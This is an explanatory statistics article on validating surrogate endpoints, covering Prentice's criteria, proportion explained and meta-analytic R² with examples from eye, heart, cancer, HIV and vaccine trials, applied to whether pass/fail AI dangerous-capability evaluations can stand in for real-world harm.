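# Can a pass/fail AI safety test stand in for real-world harm? Validating binary evaluations across model releases

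## What is a surrogate outcome, and why would AI safety testing need one?

A surrogate outcome is a result that researchers measure early and use in place of the later result they care about, which statisticians call the true outcome. Medicine often uses surrogates because many diseases develop slowly. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) discusses a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Doctors followed 3,806 men for an average of 7.4 years to find out whether the drug prevented heart disease, but they had cholesterol readings after one year. If cholesterol could stand in for heart attacks, the next similar trial could finish years sooner.

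Companies that build AI models have a similar problem with timing. Before a release, they test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The outcome that matters is real-world harm after release, which may take months or years to appear. A weapon takes time to build, and investigators may need longer still to establish that a model helped. Companies can't wait that long to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its test report for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and the one for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. That left about ten weeks to learn what harm Mythos 5.1 had done before its successor came out. In practice, companies use the test result as a surrogate for harm, whether or not anyone has shown that it is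 a valid one.

### What passes, and what fails

In a pass/fail safety evaluation, testers give a model a task or a prompt and record one of two values, such as whether it refused a harmful request or complied, or whether it broke into a practice server. On a test of dangerous skills, a "pass" for the model is a bad sign for safety. The record for one task or one attempt is an item-level result. Testers usually combine these results into a pass rate, the share of items or attempts that the model passes. Although each item is a yes or a no, the pass rate is a graded score that can take values such as 81% or 95%. A release-level verdict is a single pass or fail for the whole model, such as "threshold not crossed".

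"Binary" can refer to yes-or-no test items, pass rates built from those items, or a single pass/fail verdict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardised sets of test items) and found that 166 of them, or 79%, reduce safety to binary pass/fail rates. This figure refers to pass rates built from yes-or-no items, not to benchmarks that end in a single verdict. The paper's main criticism is that these rates count trivial and catastrophic failures alike. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

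A pass rate also leaves out how often the tested situation arises. Yu and colleagues account for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a collection of real conversations. The older model Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%), but the adjusted figures were roughly 1 and 7 exposures per 100,000 queries, respectively. These figures are closer to a measure of harm than the pass rates are, but they still count exposures rather than injuries.

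Anthropic's recent decisions on biology are a good example of release-level verdicts. Its system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models, use two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same verdicts for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

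Mythos 5.2 also stayed below CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence behind that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and nearly all of it is graded rather than pass/fail. Participants worked with the model on two research scenarios, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders' time estimates and the participants' answers are both judgments about what would have happened without the model, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it.

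Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. That seems a fair request, because three Mythos models in a row received the same answer on CB-2, and an analyst with only those answers could not tell the models apart. A single capability verdict also covers two products that could do quite different amounts of harm. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

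### Treatment effects in a small trial

The statistics of surrogates are easiest to see in a trial where both outcomes are yes or no. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) uses a trial of 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, which causes gradual vision loss. Some patients received the drug interferon-α and the others a placebo. The true outcome was the loss of at least three lines of vision on an eye chart after one year. The candidate surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months.

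| Group | Patients | Lost 2+ lines at 6 months (surrogate) | Lost 3+ lines at 1 year (true outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 103 | 38 | 39 |
| Interferon-α | 87 | 47 | 47 |

The trial assigned patients to interferon or placebo at random, so apart from the treatment, the two groups differed only by chance. Any difference in outcomes too large to be chance was therefore caused by the drug. This difference is the treatment effect, which statisticians often express as an odds ratio when the outcome is yes or no. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the odds on the drug divided by the odds on placebo. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. At six months, the odds of losing sight were 47 to 40 on interferon and 38 to 65 on placebo, which gives an odds ratio of 2.01. At one year it was 1.93. The drug did harm, roughly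 doubling the odds of losing sight.

Analysts normally use the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which equals zero when there is no effect. The effect on the surrogate, written α, is ln 2.01, or about 0.70. The effect on the true outcome, β, is ln 1.93, or about 0.66.

Researchers in this field often use R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from another accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The eye trial also recorded how many letters each patient could read. After adjusting for treatment, Buyse and Molenberghs found a correlation of 0.75 between the six-month and one-year scores. Squaring it gives an R² of about 0.56, so the early score accounts for a little over half of the variation in the later one.

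The yes-or-no versions are also closely associated. Of the 85 patients who had lost two lines at six months, 68 had lost three lines at one year, compared with 18 of the other 105. This association alone isn't enough to show that the surrogate is good.

### Why correlation is not enough

Cardiologists once had a surrogate of this kind. People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who have them are at higher risk of sudden death. Drugs can suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether doing so saves lives.

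According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them (75%), found one that suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the randomised comparison of drug and placebo, so treatment had already worked, as judged by the surrogate, for everyone in it. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which suppression should have prevented, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count of deaths as 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

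Patients with more extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, but this difference between patients did not show what would happen when a drug removed the beats. Developers could make the same mistake with an AI test. Even if models that score lower on a test of dangerous knowledge cause less harm, a developer who lowers a particular model's score has not shown that the model will cause less harm.

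### Prentice's criteria

In the year of the CAST report the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter meaning for the word. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reserves "surrogate" for a measurement on which a test for no treatment effect is also a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. Let Z stand for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, and let f(T | Z) mean the distribution of T once Z is known. The definition is then

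f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

Checking this directly would take a whole series of trials, so Prentice derived conditions that researchers can examine in one. Buyse and Molenberghs write them as four:

1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): treatment changes the surrogate.
2. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): treatment changes the true outcome.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate carries information about the true outcome.
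4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): for anyone who knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing.

The fourth condition does most of the work. If S is a yes or a no and the condition holds, the chance of the true outcome under treatment Z is

P(T=1 | Z) = P(T=1 | S=0) + [P(T=1 | S=1) − P(T=1 | S=0)] × P(S=1 | Z).

Treatment appears only in the last factor, so it can change the true outcome only by changing how many people have S=1. The third condition ensures that the bracket is not zero, so any such change does affect the true outcome. The fourth condition failed in CAST. If extra beats raise the risk of death, and the drugs affected that risk only by removing extra beats, deaths should have fallen, but they did not.

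A binary surrogate is easier to handle than a graded one in one narrow respect. Buyse and Molenberghs prove that the criteria always match Prentice's definition when the surrogate is binary, but can fail to match it when the surrogate has more than two values. In their counterexample, the surrogate has three grades, which carry risks of 20%, 50% and 80%. An imaginary treatment moves 200 of 500 patients out of the middle grade, half to the better grade and half to the worse. The surrogate changes a great deal, but the true outcome occurs in 280 of 500 patients with or without treatment.

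Under this definition, a surrogate is valid for a particular treatment, not for every intervention. Prentice expects that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs, but doubts that it could in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol. A claim that an AI test is valid therefore has to specify which changes to a model it covers.

### The proportion explained

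The fourth condition is awkward to test because researchers must show that an effect is absent. In the eye trial, adjusting for the surrogate reduces the odds ratio for interferon's effect on one-year vision from 1.93 to 1.44, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1 (p = 0.34). The surrogate might capture the whole effect, or 190 patients might be too few to detect the remainder.

Freedman and colleagues suggested measuring how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. With β as the treatment effect on the true outcome, and β_S as the same effect after adjustment for the surrogate, the proportion explained is

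PE = 1 − β_S / β.

A perfect surrogate should explain all of the treatment's effect, which is a proportion of 1. Freedman and colleagues considered the case convincing only if the lower end of the confidence interval for this proportion was above 0.5, or even 0.75. In the cholestyramine trial, the drug's effect shrank from −0.261 to −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol, so cholesterol appeared to explain half of the benefit, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. In the eye trial, the estimated proportion was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

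The intervals are this wide because β is in the denominator, and most trials measure β imprecisely. Freedman and colleagues calculated how likely a trial is to show that a surrogate explains at least half of the treatment effect when it actually explains the entire effect. If the treatment effect is twice its standard error, roughly the usual bar for statistical significance, the chance is at best about 39%. At four standard errors, it can reach 92%. But effects that clear are rare, and Buyse and Molenberghs point out that researchers who already know the effect on the true outcome so precisely hardly need a surrogate.

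More patients would narrow the interval, but they would not make the proportion explained a true proportion. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, show that for continuous outcomes it combines the link between the two outcomes within patients, the link between the two treatment effects, and the ratio of the outcomes' spreads. That ratio has no bearing on how good the surrogate is, yet changing it can give a surrogate that predicts perfectly any positive value. Estimates from real trials have also fallen outside the range of 0 to 1, at 1.34 in a set of ovarian cancer trials and −0.94, with an unbounded interval, in a schizophrenia trial.

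### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed to keep the useful ingredients apart. The relative effect is the treatment effect on the true outcome divided by the treatment effect on the surrogate:

RE = β / α.

In the eye trial, RE is 0.66 / 0.70, or 0.94, so the drug affected both outcomes to almost the same degree. In principle, a researcher could measure a new drug's effect on the surrogate and multiply it by RE to predict the drug's effect on the true outcome. The adjusted association measures how closely S and T are related among patients who had the same treatment. For yes-or-no outcomes it is again an odds ratio, here 18.5.

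A doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient will lose more sight can use the adjusted association. A regulator deciding on a drug needs the relative effect, and so would anyone who wants to know whether a change that improves an AI model's test result will also reduce harm. The relative effect is harder to estimate precisely. The confidence interval for the adjusted association runs from 8.9 to 38.8, so the link is clearly strong. For the relative effect it runs from 0.20 to 3.15, so the drug's effect on vision at one year could be anywhere from a fifth of its effect at six months to about three times as large. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate that with ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 0.73 and 1.20.

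### Why one trial cannot settle it

Bigger trials would help with this up to a point, but they don't solve the main problem. Using the relative effect for a new drug means assuming that the effect stays the same from trial to trial, and Molenberghs and colleagues stress that no single trial can test this assumption.

On a graph with the effect on the surrogate (α) on the horizontal axis and the effect on the true outcome (β) on the vertical axis, the eye trial is a single point, at 0.70 and 0.66. If the relative effect is constant, the two effects are related by a straight line from the origin through that point, with a slope of 0.94. But the line β = 0.31 + 0.5α passes through the same point. For a new drug that has no effect on the surrogate, the first line predicts no effect on sight after a year, while the second predicts that the odds of losing sight rise by more than a third. Adding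 patients to the eye trial would locate the point more precisely but would not show which line is correct.

A developer who compared one new model with its predecessor, first on a safety test and later on actual harm, would also have only one data point. To fit a line, researchers need to measure both effects in many comparisons. Buyse et al. (2000) therefore extended the relative effect and the adjusted association to data from several randomised experiments.

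## How do many trials together show whether a surrogate works?

With several trials, researchers can plot several points on the graph of treatment effects and see how close they lie to a line. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) built a statistical model for this in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. Their meta-analysis (a joint analysis of data from several trials) needs individual patients' records of both the surrogate and the true outcome. Analysts use it to estimate the individual-level association (how closely the two outcomes go together in patients who had the same treatment) and the trial-level association (how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome). The original model is for continuous outcomes, such as the number of letters a patient can read, so yes-or-no outcomes need adapted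 versions.

To validate a surrogate, researchers need treatment effects that differ between trials, although such differences are a nuisance in an ordinary meta-analysis, which usually seeks one average effect. If treatment had exactly the same effects in every trial, all the points would coincide and nobody could fit a line through them. Buyse and colleagues also find a link between the effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome more convincing if it holds across trials with different patients, designs and treatment regimens.

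### Stage one: two regressions in each trial

Let i be the number of the trial and j the number of the patient within it. Z is 1 for patients who had the new treatment and 0 for the others. Within each trial, analysts regress both outcomes on treatment:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

The intercepts μ_Si and μ_Ti are the average outcomes in the control group of trial i, and α_i and β_i are the trial's two treatment effects. The errors ε are how far each patient's results lie from the averages of their own group. A patient who reads more letters than the group average at six months will probably still do so at one year, so the two errors are correlated. Buyse and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with variances σ_SS and σ_TT and covariance σ_ST (a measure of how much they vary together), and that all three are the same in every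 trial.

The individual-level R² follows from these numbers. Before anyone looks at the surrogate, a patient's true outcome varies around the group average with variance σ_TT. For a patient whose surrogate result is known, the variance that remains is σ_TT − σ_ST²/σ_SS. The surrogate has therefore removed this share of the variance:

R² (individual) = σ_ST² / (σ_SS σ_TT).

This is the squared correlation between the two outcomes after adjusting for the trial and the treatment. It extends the adjusted association from one trial to many.

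### Stage two: the trials as a sample

Stage one summarises each trial with four numbers: two intercepts and two treatment effects. Buyse and colleagues treat these as draws from a four-dimensional normal distribution with means μ_S, μ_T, α and β. Its covariance matrix, D, has ten distinct entries (four variances and six covariances). The most important are d_aa and d_bb, the variances across trials of the treatment effects on the surrogate and the true outcome, and d_ab, the covariance of the two effects.

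Suppose that a new trial, number 0, has results for the surrogate but not yet for the true outcome. Someone who ignored the surrogate would predict the average effect, β, and the actual effect would vary around this prediction with variance d_bb. Someone who knows the new trial's effect on the surrogate, α_0, can do better:

predicted β_0 = β + (d_ab / d_aa) × (α_0 − α)

remaining variance = d_bb − d_ab² / d_aa.

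The first formula is a straight line through the average of the trials, with slope d_ab / d_aa. The trial-level R² is the share of the variance that the surrogate has removed:

R² (trial) = d_ab² / (d_aa d_bb).

This is the reduced form, which uses the treatment effects alone. The full form also uses the average surrogate result in the new trial's control group, since a treatment may work differently in trials where patients are sicker to begin with. If d_SS is the variance of the surrogate's intercept, and d_Sa and d_Sb are its covariances with the two effects, the full form is

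R² (trial) = (d_Sb² d_aa − 2 d_Sb d_ab d_Sa + d_ab² d_SS) / [(d_SS d_aa − d_Sa²) d_bb].

When the intercept is unrelated to both effects, d_Sa and d_Sb are zero and the formula simplifies to the reduced one. The full and reduced formulas gave almost identical results in both data sets that Buyse and colleagues analysed.

Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid if both R² values are "sufficiently close to one", but set no cut-off. They call it perfect if both equal one. Unlike Prentice's criteria, theirs don't require the treatment to have a significant effect on either outcome. The treatment's average effect on the surrogate could even be zero, as long as the variation in that effect between trials predicts the effect on the true outcome.

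Analysts can fit both stages at once in a random-effects model, or run the regressions first and then compare the estimated effects. Fitting both at once is more elegant, but the software often fails to find a solution. Buyse and colleagues simulated trials of ten patients each, with small differences between trials. The software found a solution in 491 of 500 runs with 50 trials, but in only 218 of 500 with ten trials.

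### Six invented trials

The trials in this table are invented. Each compares an eye drug with a placebo. The effect is how many more letters treated patients can read, on average, than placebo patients at six months (the surrogate) and at one year (the true outcome). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the trials are large enough that estimation error is negligible.

| Invented trial | Effect at six months (α_i) | Effect at one year (β_i) |
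|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 4 |
| F | 8 | 5 |

The average effect is 4 letters at six months and 3 letters at one year. The variances are d_aa = 8.4 and d_bb = 2.8, and the covariance is d_ab = 4.2. The slope is therefore 4.2 / 8.4 = 0.5, and the line is β = 1 + 0.5α. The trial-level R² is 4.2² / (8.4 × 2.8) = 0.75.

Suppose a seventh trial finds an effect of 7 letters at six months. The line predicts an effect of 4.5 letters at one year, with a remaining variance of 2.8 − 4.2²/8.4 = 0.7. If the line were known exactly, the one-year effect would have a 95% chance of lying between 2.9 and 6.1 letters. Without the six-month result, the prediction would be 3 letters and the range −0.3 to 6.3, so the surrogate halves the width of the range. But the line is only estimated from six trials, and an ordinary regression interval, which allows for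 error in that estimate, runs from 1.4 to 7.6 letters.

A researcher who had only trial C would do worse. The relative effect in that trial is 4/3, so the researcher would predict an effect of 9.3 letters for the seventh trial, nearly twice the largest one-year effect in the table.

The individual-level R² doesn't depend on the table. Suppose patients' scores have a variance around their group's average of 100 at six months and 144 at one year, with a covariance of 84. Then R² (individual) is 84² / (100 × 144) = 0.49, regardless of the drug's effect.

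A real trial only estimates the effect on the surrogate. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, describe two ways to make the prediction from that estimate. If the new trial comes from the same population of trials as the old ones, an unusually large estimate is probably partly luck, so the prediction should move towards the average. If the estimate in the seventh trial had a standard error of 2 letters, the slope would fall from 4.2 / 8.4, or 0.5, to 4.2 / (8.4 + 2²), or about 0.34, and the prediction would fall from 4.5 to 4.0 letters. If the new trial is unlike the old ones in the size of its effect, but the same line still applies, analysts should use the original slope.

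### Ovarian cancer and eye disease

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on two sets of real data. The first came from four trials that compared two combinations of chemotherapy drugs in 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed and the true outcome was survival time, both on a logarithmic scale. Four trials were too few for the method, so they split the two larger trials by treatment centre. This gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each.

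The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. Buyse and colleagues also used the centres in the two larger trials to predict the effect on survival in each of the smaller ones. The predictions of 0.17 and 0.10 were close to the observed effects of 0.14 and 0.03, but the test was easy to pass because the observed effects had standard errors of 0.14 and 0.22. Buyse and colleagues concluded that time to progression can stand in for survival in advanced ovarian cancer, but the time saved would be modest because most patients die within a year of progression.

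The second data set was the trial of interferon for macular degeneration, which Buyse and colleagues divided by centre into 36 groups of 2 to 18 patients. This time they used the change in vision on a continuous scale. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48, and they judged both too low for six-month vision to be a reliable surrogate for vision at one year. Their earlier analysis of the trial as a whole had been inconclusive.

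Treating centres as trials can exaggerate the link between the two effects. In a centre with two patients, the estimated effects are mostly noise, and because the same patients supply both estimates, a patient who happens to do well pushes both in the same direction. The estimates can then line up even if the true effects do not. Burzykowski warns in the lecture slides *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* that the correlation between estimated effects can reflect the correlation between their errors, and calls validation on centres "problematic". In the ovarian data, outcomes were closely linked within patients, so this could account for some of the 0.94. A random-effects model, which separates real differences between units from noise, gave a similar R² of 0.95. But its standard error was 0.098, compared with 0.017 for the simpler analysis, so the evidence is weaker than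 the 0.94 alone suggests.

### What a perfect R² would leave open

If the trial-level R² were exactly 1, a new trial's true effect on the surrogate would exactly determine its effect on the true outcome, provided the new trial came from the same population as the old ones.

Researchers need the line itself as well as R², because R² doesn't depend on whether the line slopes up or down, or on where it crosses the vertical axis. Even with an R² of 1, the line could slope down, and a treatment that improves the surrogate could worsen the true outcome. If every invented trial lay exactly on the line β = 1 + 0.5α, R² would also be 1, yet a drug with no effect at six months would still add a letter at one year.

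Even a perfect R² would not show that the surrogate is part of how the treatment works. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) notes that a high correlation between effects is useful for prediction but doesn't establish a causal path. This matters most for a new kind of treatment, which might change the surrogate by a different route. The 2000 paper calls the assumption that a new treatment will follow the old relationship a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology.

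A strong trial-level result can depend heavily on a single trial, as data from advanced colorectal cancer show. Burzykowski lists treatment effects on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and overall survival in ten trials. The trial-level R² was 0.93, or 0.98 after correction for estimation error. But in one trial, with 148 patients, both effects were about three times as large as in any other. Without that trial, the uncorrected R² is about 0.55.

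Buyse, Saad and colleagues report that a later meta-analysis of 22 trials and 16,762 patients found an R² of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.68). They suggest that the link weakened because more patients could get effective drugs after their cancer had progressed. A single trial's influence on the earlier figure may also partly explain the change.

### Why one level says nothing about the other

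The formulas suggest that the two kinds of association are separate. The individual-level R² depends on the variances and covariance of patients' errors, the trial-level R² depends on D, and the model does not link the two. Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, gives a proof with two constructed cases in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper on when a company can release a change to an AI product based on tests alone, without an experiment on users. His proof concerns Prentice's conditions, which, like the individual-level R², describe what happens within a trial.

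In the first case, Prentice's conditions hold in every trial, but the effect on the surrogate is useless for predicting the effect on the true outcome. Treatment raises the surrogate by either 1 or 2 units, and it affects the true outcome only through the surrogate. But the amount by which each unit of the surrogate changes the true outcome differs from trial to trial. There are four kinds of trial, all equally likely:

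| Effect on the surrogate | Change in the true outcome per unit of the surrogate | Effect on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within any one of these trials, the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the surrogate. However, a researcher who learns that a new treatment raised the surrogate by 2 units instead of 1 still can't tell whether it helps or harms. The chance of harm is one half in both cases, and the trial-level R² is zero.

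In the second case, within each trial, treatment raises both outcomes by the same amount, but this amount varies between trials. Otherwise, each patient's two outcomes vary independently. The two effects are equal in every trial, so the trial-level R² is 1. But among patients who had the same treatment, those with a high surrogate result do no better than the others, so the individual-level R² is zero. Prentice's fourth condition fails because knowing whether a patient was treated still helps to predict the true outcome after the surrogate is known.

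In the first case, the individual-level and trial-level R² of Buyse and colleagues would both be zero, because their model has a single covariance for all trials and the positive and negative links would cancel out. With a small change to the example, the individual-level R² can be close to 1 while the trial-level R² is zero. This can happen if patients who are healthier to begin with do better on both outcomes, but treatment affects the two outcomes by separate routes, with effects that are unrelated across trials.

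Buyse, Saad and colleagues consider this kind of confounding a main reason why patient-level and trial-level associations differ in practice. Their example is 12 breast cancer trials in which patients had drug treatment before surgery. Patients with no detectable tumour left after the drugs had less than half the rate of later events such as relapse or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, so a drug that made more tumours disappear did not predictably reduce those later events.

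Buyse and colleagues argued in 2000 that a surrogate with a low individual-level R² is unlikely to be good, even if its trial-level R² is 1. They saw a close link within patients as a sign that the two outcomes are causally connected. Such a link seems reasonable as supporting evidence, especially for a new treatment, but Schultzberg's second case shows that prediction doesn't strictly require it.

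### Assumptions that the data cannot test

Stijven and Gilbert spell out the assumptions researchers need to estimate a trial-level association, which papers on the method often leave unstated. The most basic is that the trials are independent draws from a single population of trials. In their application, this population is all the large COVID-19 vaccine trials that someone could have run in 2020 and 2021, a definition they admit is vague. No one drew the actual trials at random from a list of possible ones, and no one can tell from the data whether they are typical. Any conclusion also applies only to that population, so a surrogate that works there might fail for a vaccine with a different mechanism or against a different variant of the virus.

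They also assume that each trial gives unbiased estimates of both treatment effects and of how much those estimates would vary by chance. These assumptions are easier to defend because standard methods approximately satisfy them in large trials.

Researchers who use the usual version of the model also assume that the estimates and the true effects both follow normal distributions, and that a trial's size and precision are unrelated to its true effects. The last assumption would fail if, for example, companies ran larger trials whenever they expected a small benefit. Researchers could in principle check the shape of the distributions, but most have only a handful of trials, so such checks would detect only large departures from normality.

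Six trials can leave a surrogate's value very uncertain, as the vaccine data show. Stijven and Gilbert had five trials, one of which they split into two stages to make six, and used antibody levels a few weeks after vaccination as a surrogate for protection against symptomatic infection. For the antibody measure that best matched the circulating strains, the correlation between the treatment effects on antibodies and on infection was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.91. Squaring these figures gives an R² of 0.59, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.83, so the surrogate could be almost worthless or very good even though most of the trials had thousands of participants.

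Stijven and Gilbert's main proposal is to combine several early measurements into one score, called a surrogate index, and validate it in the same way. Using the index raised the correlation to 0.88, but the interval still ran from 0.34 to 0.95.

### The Bayesian alternative

Three years before the paper by Buyse and colleagues, Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, had proposed a model that needs less data and makes fewer assumptions about the surrogate. They start with a pair of estimated effects from each trial, along with their standard errors and the correlation between their errors. The true effects then follow a line with some scatter:

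β_i = λ_0 + λ_1 α_i + scatter with variance τ².

A perfect surrogate would have an intercept λ_0 of zero, a nonzero slope λ_1, and no scatter (τ² = 0). The intercept is useful alongside R² because it shows whether treatments tend to affect the true outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't capture. The invented eye trials would fail this test because their line has an intercept of 1.

Daniels and Hughes use trial summaries, which are often available in published reports, so they don't need every patient's records. However, their model does not estimate the individual-level association. Published reports also rarely include the correlation between the errors of the two estimates. Daniels and Hughes suggest calculating it from patient data where possible, and otherwise assuming a small value and checking whether other values change the conclusion.

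Another difference is that Buyse and colleagues treat the effects on the surrogate as draws from a normal distribution, while Daniels and Hughes treat each one as a separate unknown number. Daniels and Hughes avoid assuming a distribution because it would depend partly on an arbitrary choice. When a trial compares two active drugs, someone has to decide which one counts as the new treatment, and swapping them reverses the sign of both effects. The distribution could also have two peaks if the trials tested one strong drug and one weak one. Avoiding the assumption makes the estimates somewhat less precise when the distribution is known.

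The model is Bayesian, so analysts begin with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and update it with the data. To predict the effect in a new trial, they average over all the lines and amounts of scatter that remain plausible. The prediction therefore includes uncertainty about the line, scatter around it, and error in the new surrogate estimate. With few trials, the choice of prior for τ² can affect the answer, so Daniels and Hughes try three priors and recommend comparing the results.

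They applied the model to 15 trials of HIV drugs. The surrogate was the six-month change in the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the true outcome was AIDS or death within two years. One trial compared two doses of didanosine with an older drug, zidovudine. The higher dose raised the CD4 count by 16 cells more than zidovudine did, and the lower dose by 22 cells more. These effects on the surrogate are similar, but the hazard ratios for AIDS or death were 1.20 for the higher dose and 0.70 for the lower one. Chance could account for part of this gap, and the rest would be the scatter around the line that τ² measures.

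The basic model fits one line to all treatments, which may be too simple when the treatments work in different ways. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* extends the model so that the line can differ between treatment classes.

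## How is a yes-or-no surrogate validated in medicine?

Doctors record many surrogates as a yes or a no, such as whether any cancer cells remain after treatment. The two-stage model needs some changes to handle them, but analysts can still estimate the effects in each trial and then compare them across trials. The treatment effect on a yes-or-no outcome is fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to measure how closely the surrogate and the final outcome are associated within patients. Statisticians have at least three ways to do this.

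### The treatment effect stays graded

Each patient's result is yes or no, but a trial's treatment effect can take a range of values because it is calculated from many patients. A single pass/fail verdict on an AI model doesn't have this advantage. Analysts usually express the effect as a log odds ratio, which was 0.70 for the yes-or-no surrogate in the eye trial. If the true outcome is the time until something happens, they use the logarithm of a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups. The formula for the trial-level R² is the same as before.

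The precision of the effect now depends on how common the outcome is. The standard error of a log odds ratio is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d),

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of patients with and without the outcome in the two groups. In the eye trial these numbers were 47, 40, 38 and 65 at six months, so the standard error is 0.30. The smallest number matters most. In a trial with 100 patients per group, the standard error is 0.29 if 50 treated patients and 40 control patients have the outcome, but 0.88 if only four and two do. If nobody in one group has the outcome, the log odds ratio is infinite. Analysts then have to drop the trial or add a small number such as 0.5 to each count, which can bias the result.

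Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Use of copula to model within‐study association in bivariate meta‐analysis*, avoid this problem by modelling the counts themselves. Suppose that r of the n patients in a group have the surrogate outcome. The model treats r as a draw from a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The log odds for trial i are

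ln[p / (1 − p)] = μ_Si + α_i Z,

where Z is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the control group. The true outcome has an equation of the same kind, with μ_Ti and β_i. As before, the two effects vary between trials according to a normal distribution, and the square of their correlation is the trial-level R².

The same patients supply both counts, so chance tends to raise or lower them together. Papanikos and colleagues model this correlation with a copula, a function that combines two distributions into a joint one without changing either. Analysts must estimate the strength of the correlation from patients' records or from other studies.

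Papanikos and colleagues compared the methods on simulated sets of 30 trials in which the true correlation between the effects was 0.8. When about half of the patients had each outcome, log odds ratios worked as well as the copula model. When 95% had each outcome, log odds ratios gave correlations that were too low. Modelling the counts but ignoring the link between them often gave correlations that were too high. The copula model did best overall, but no method did well when 95% of patients had each outcome and each group had about 150 patients. Such a group has only seven or eight patients without the outcome, which is too few to compare treatments precisely.

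They also analysed ten real trials of drugs for chronic myeloid leukaemia. The surrogate was the disappearance of the cancer's characteristic chromosome after 12 months, and the true outcome was survival without relapse or other events for 24 months. Most patients did well regardless of treatment. In one trial, 276 of 281 treated patients and 267 of 283 control patients had no events. The estimated correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome was 0.36 with log odds ratios, 0.50 with the copula model and 0.61 with unlinked counts. All three intervals ran almost from −1 to 1, so the choice of model hardly mattered.

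### Three measures of association within patients

The individual-level R² for continuous outcomes doesn't carry over directly, because a yes-or-no outcome has no normally distributed error.

One solution is to assume that a continuous measurement lies behind the yes or no. This hidden measurement is called a latent variable. If S* is the latent variable and c is a cut-off, then

S = 1 if S* > c, and S = 0 otherwise.

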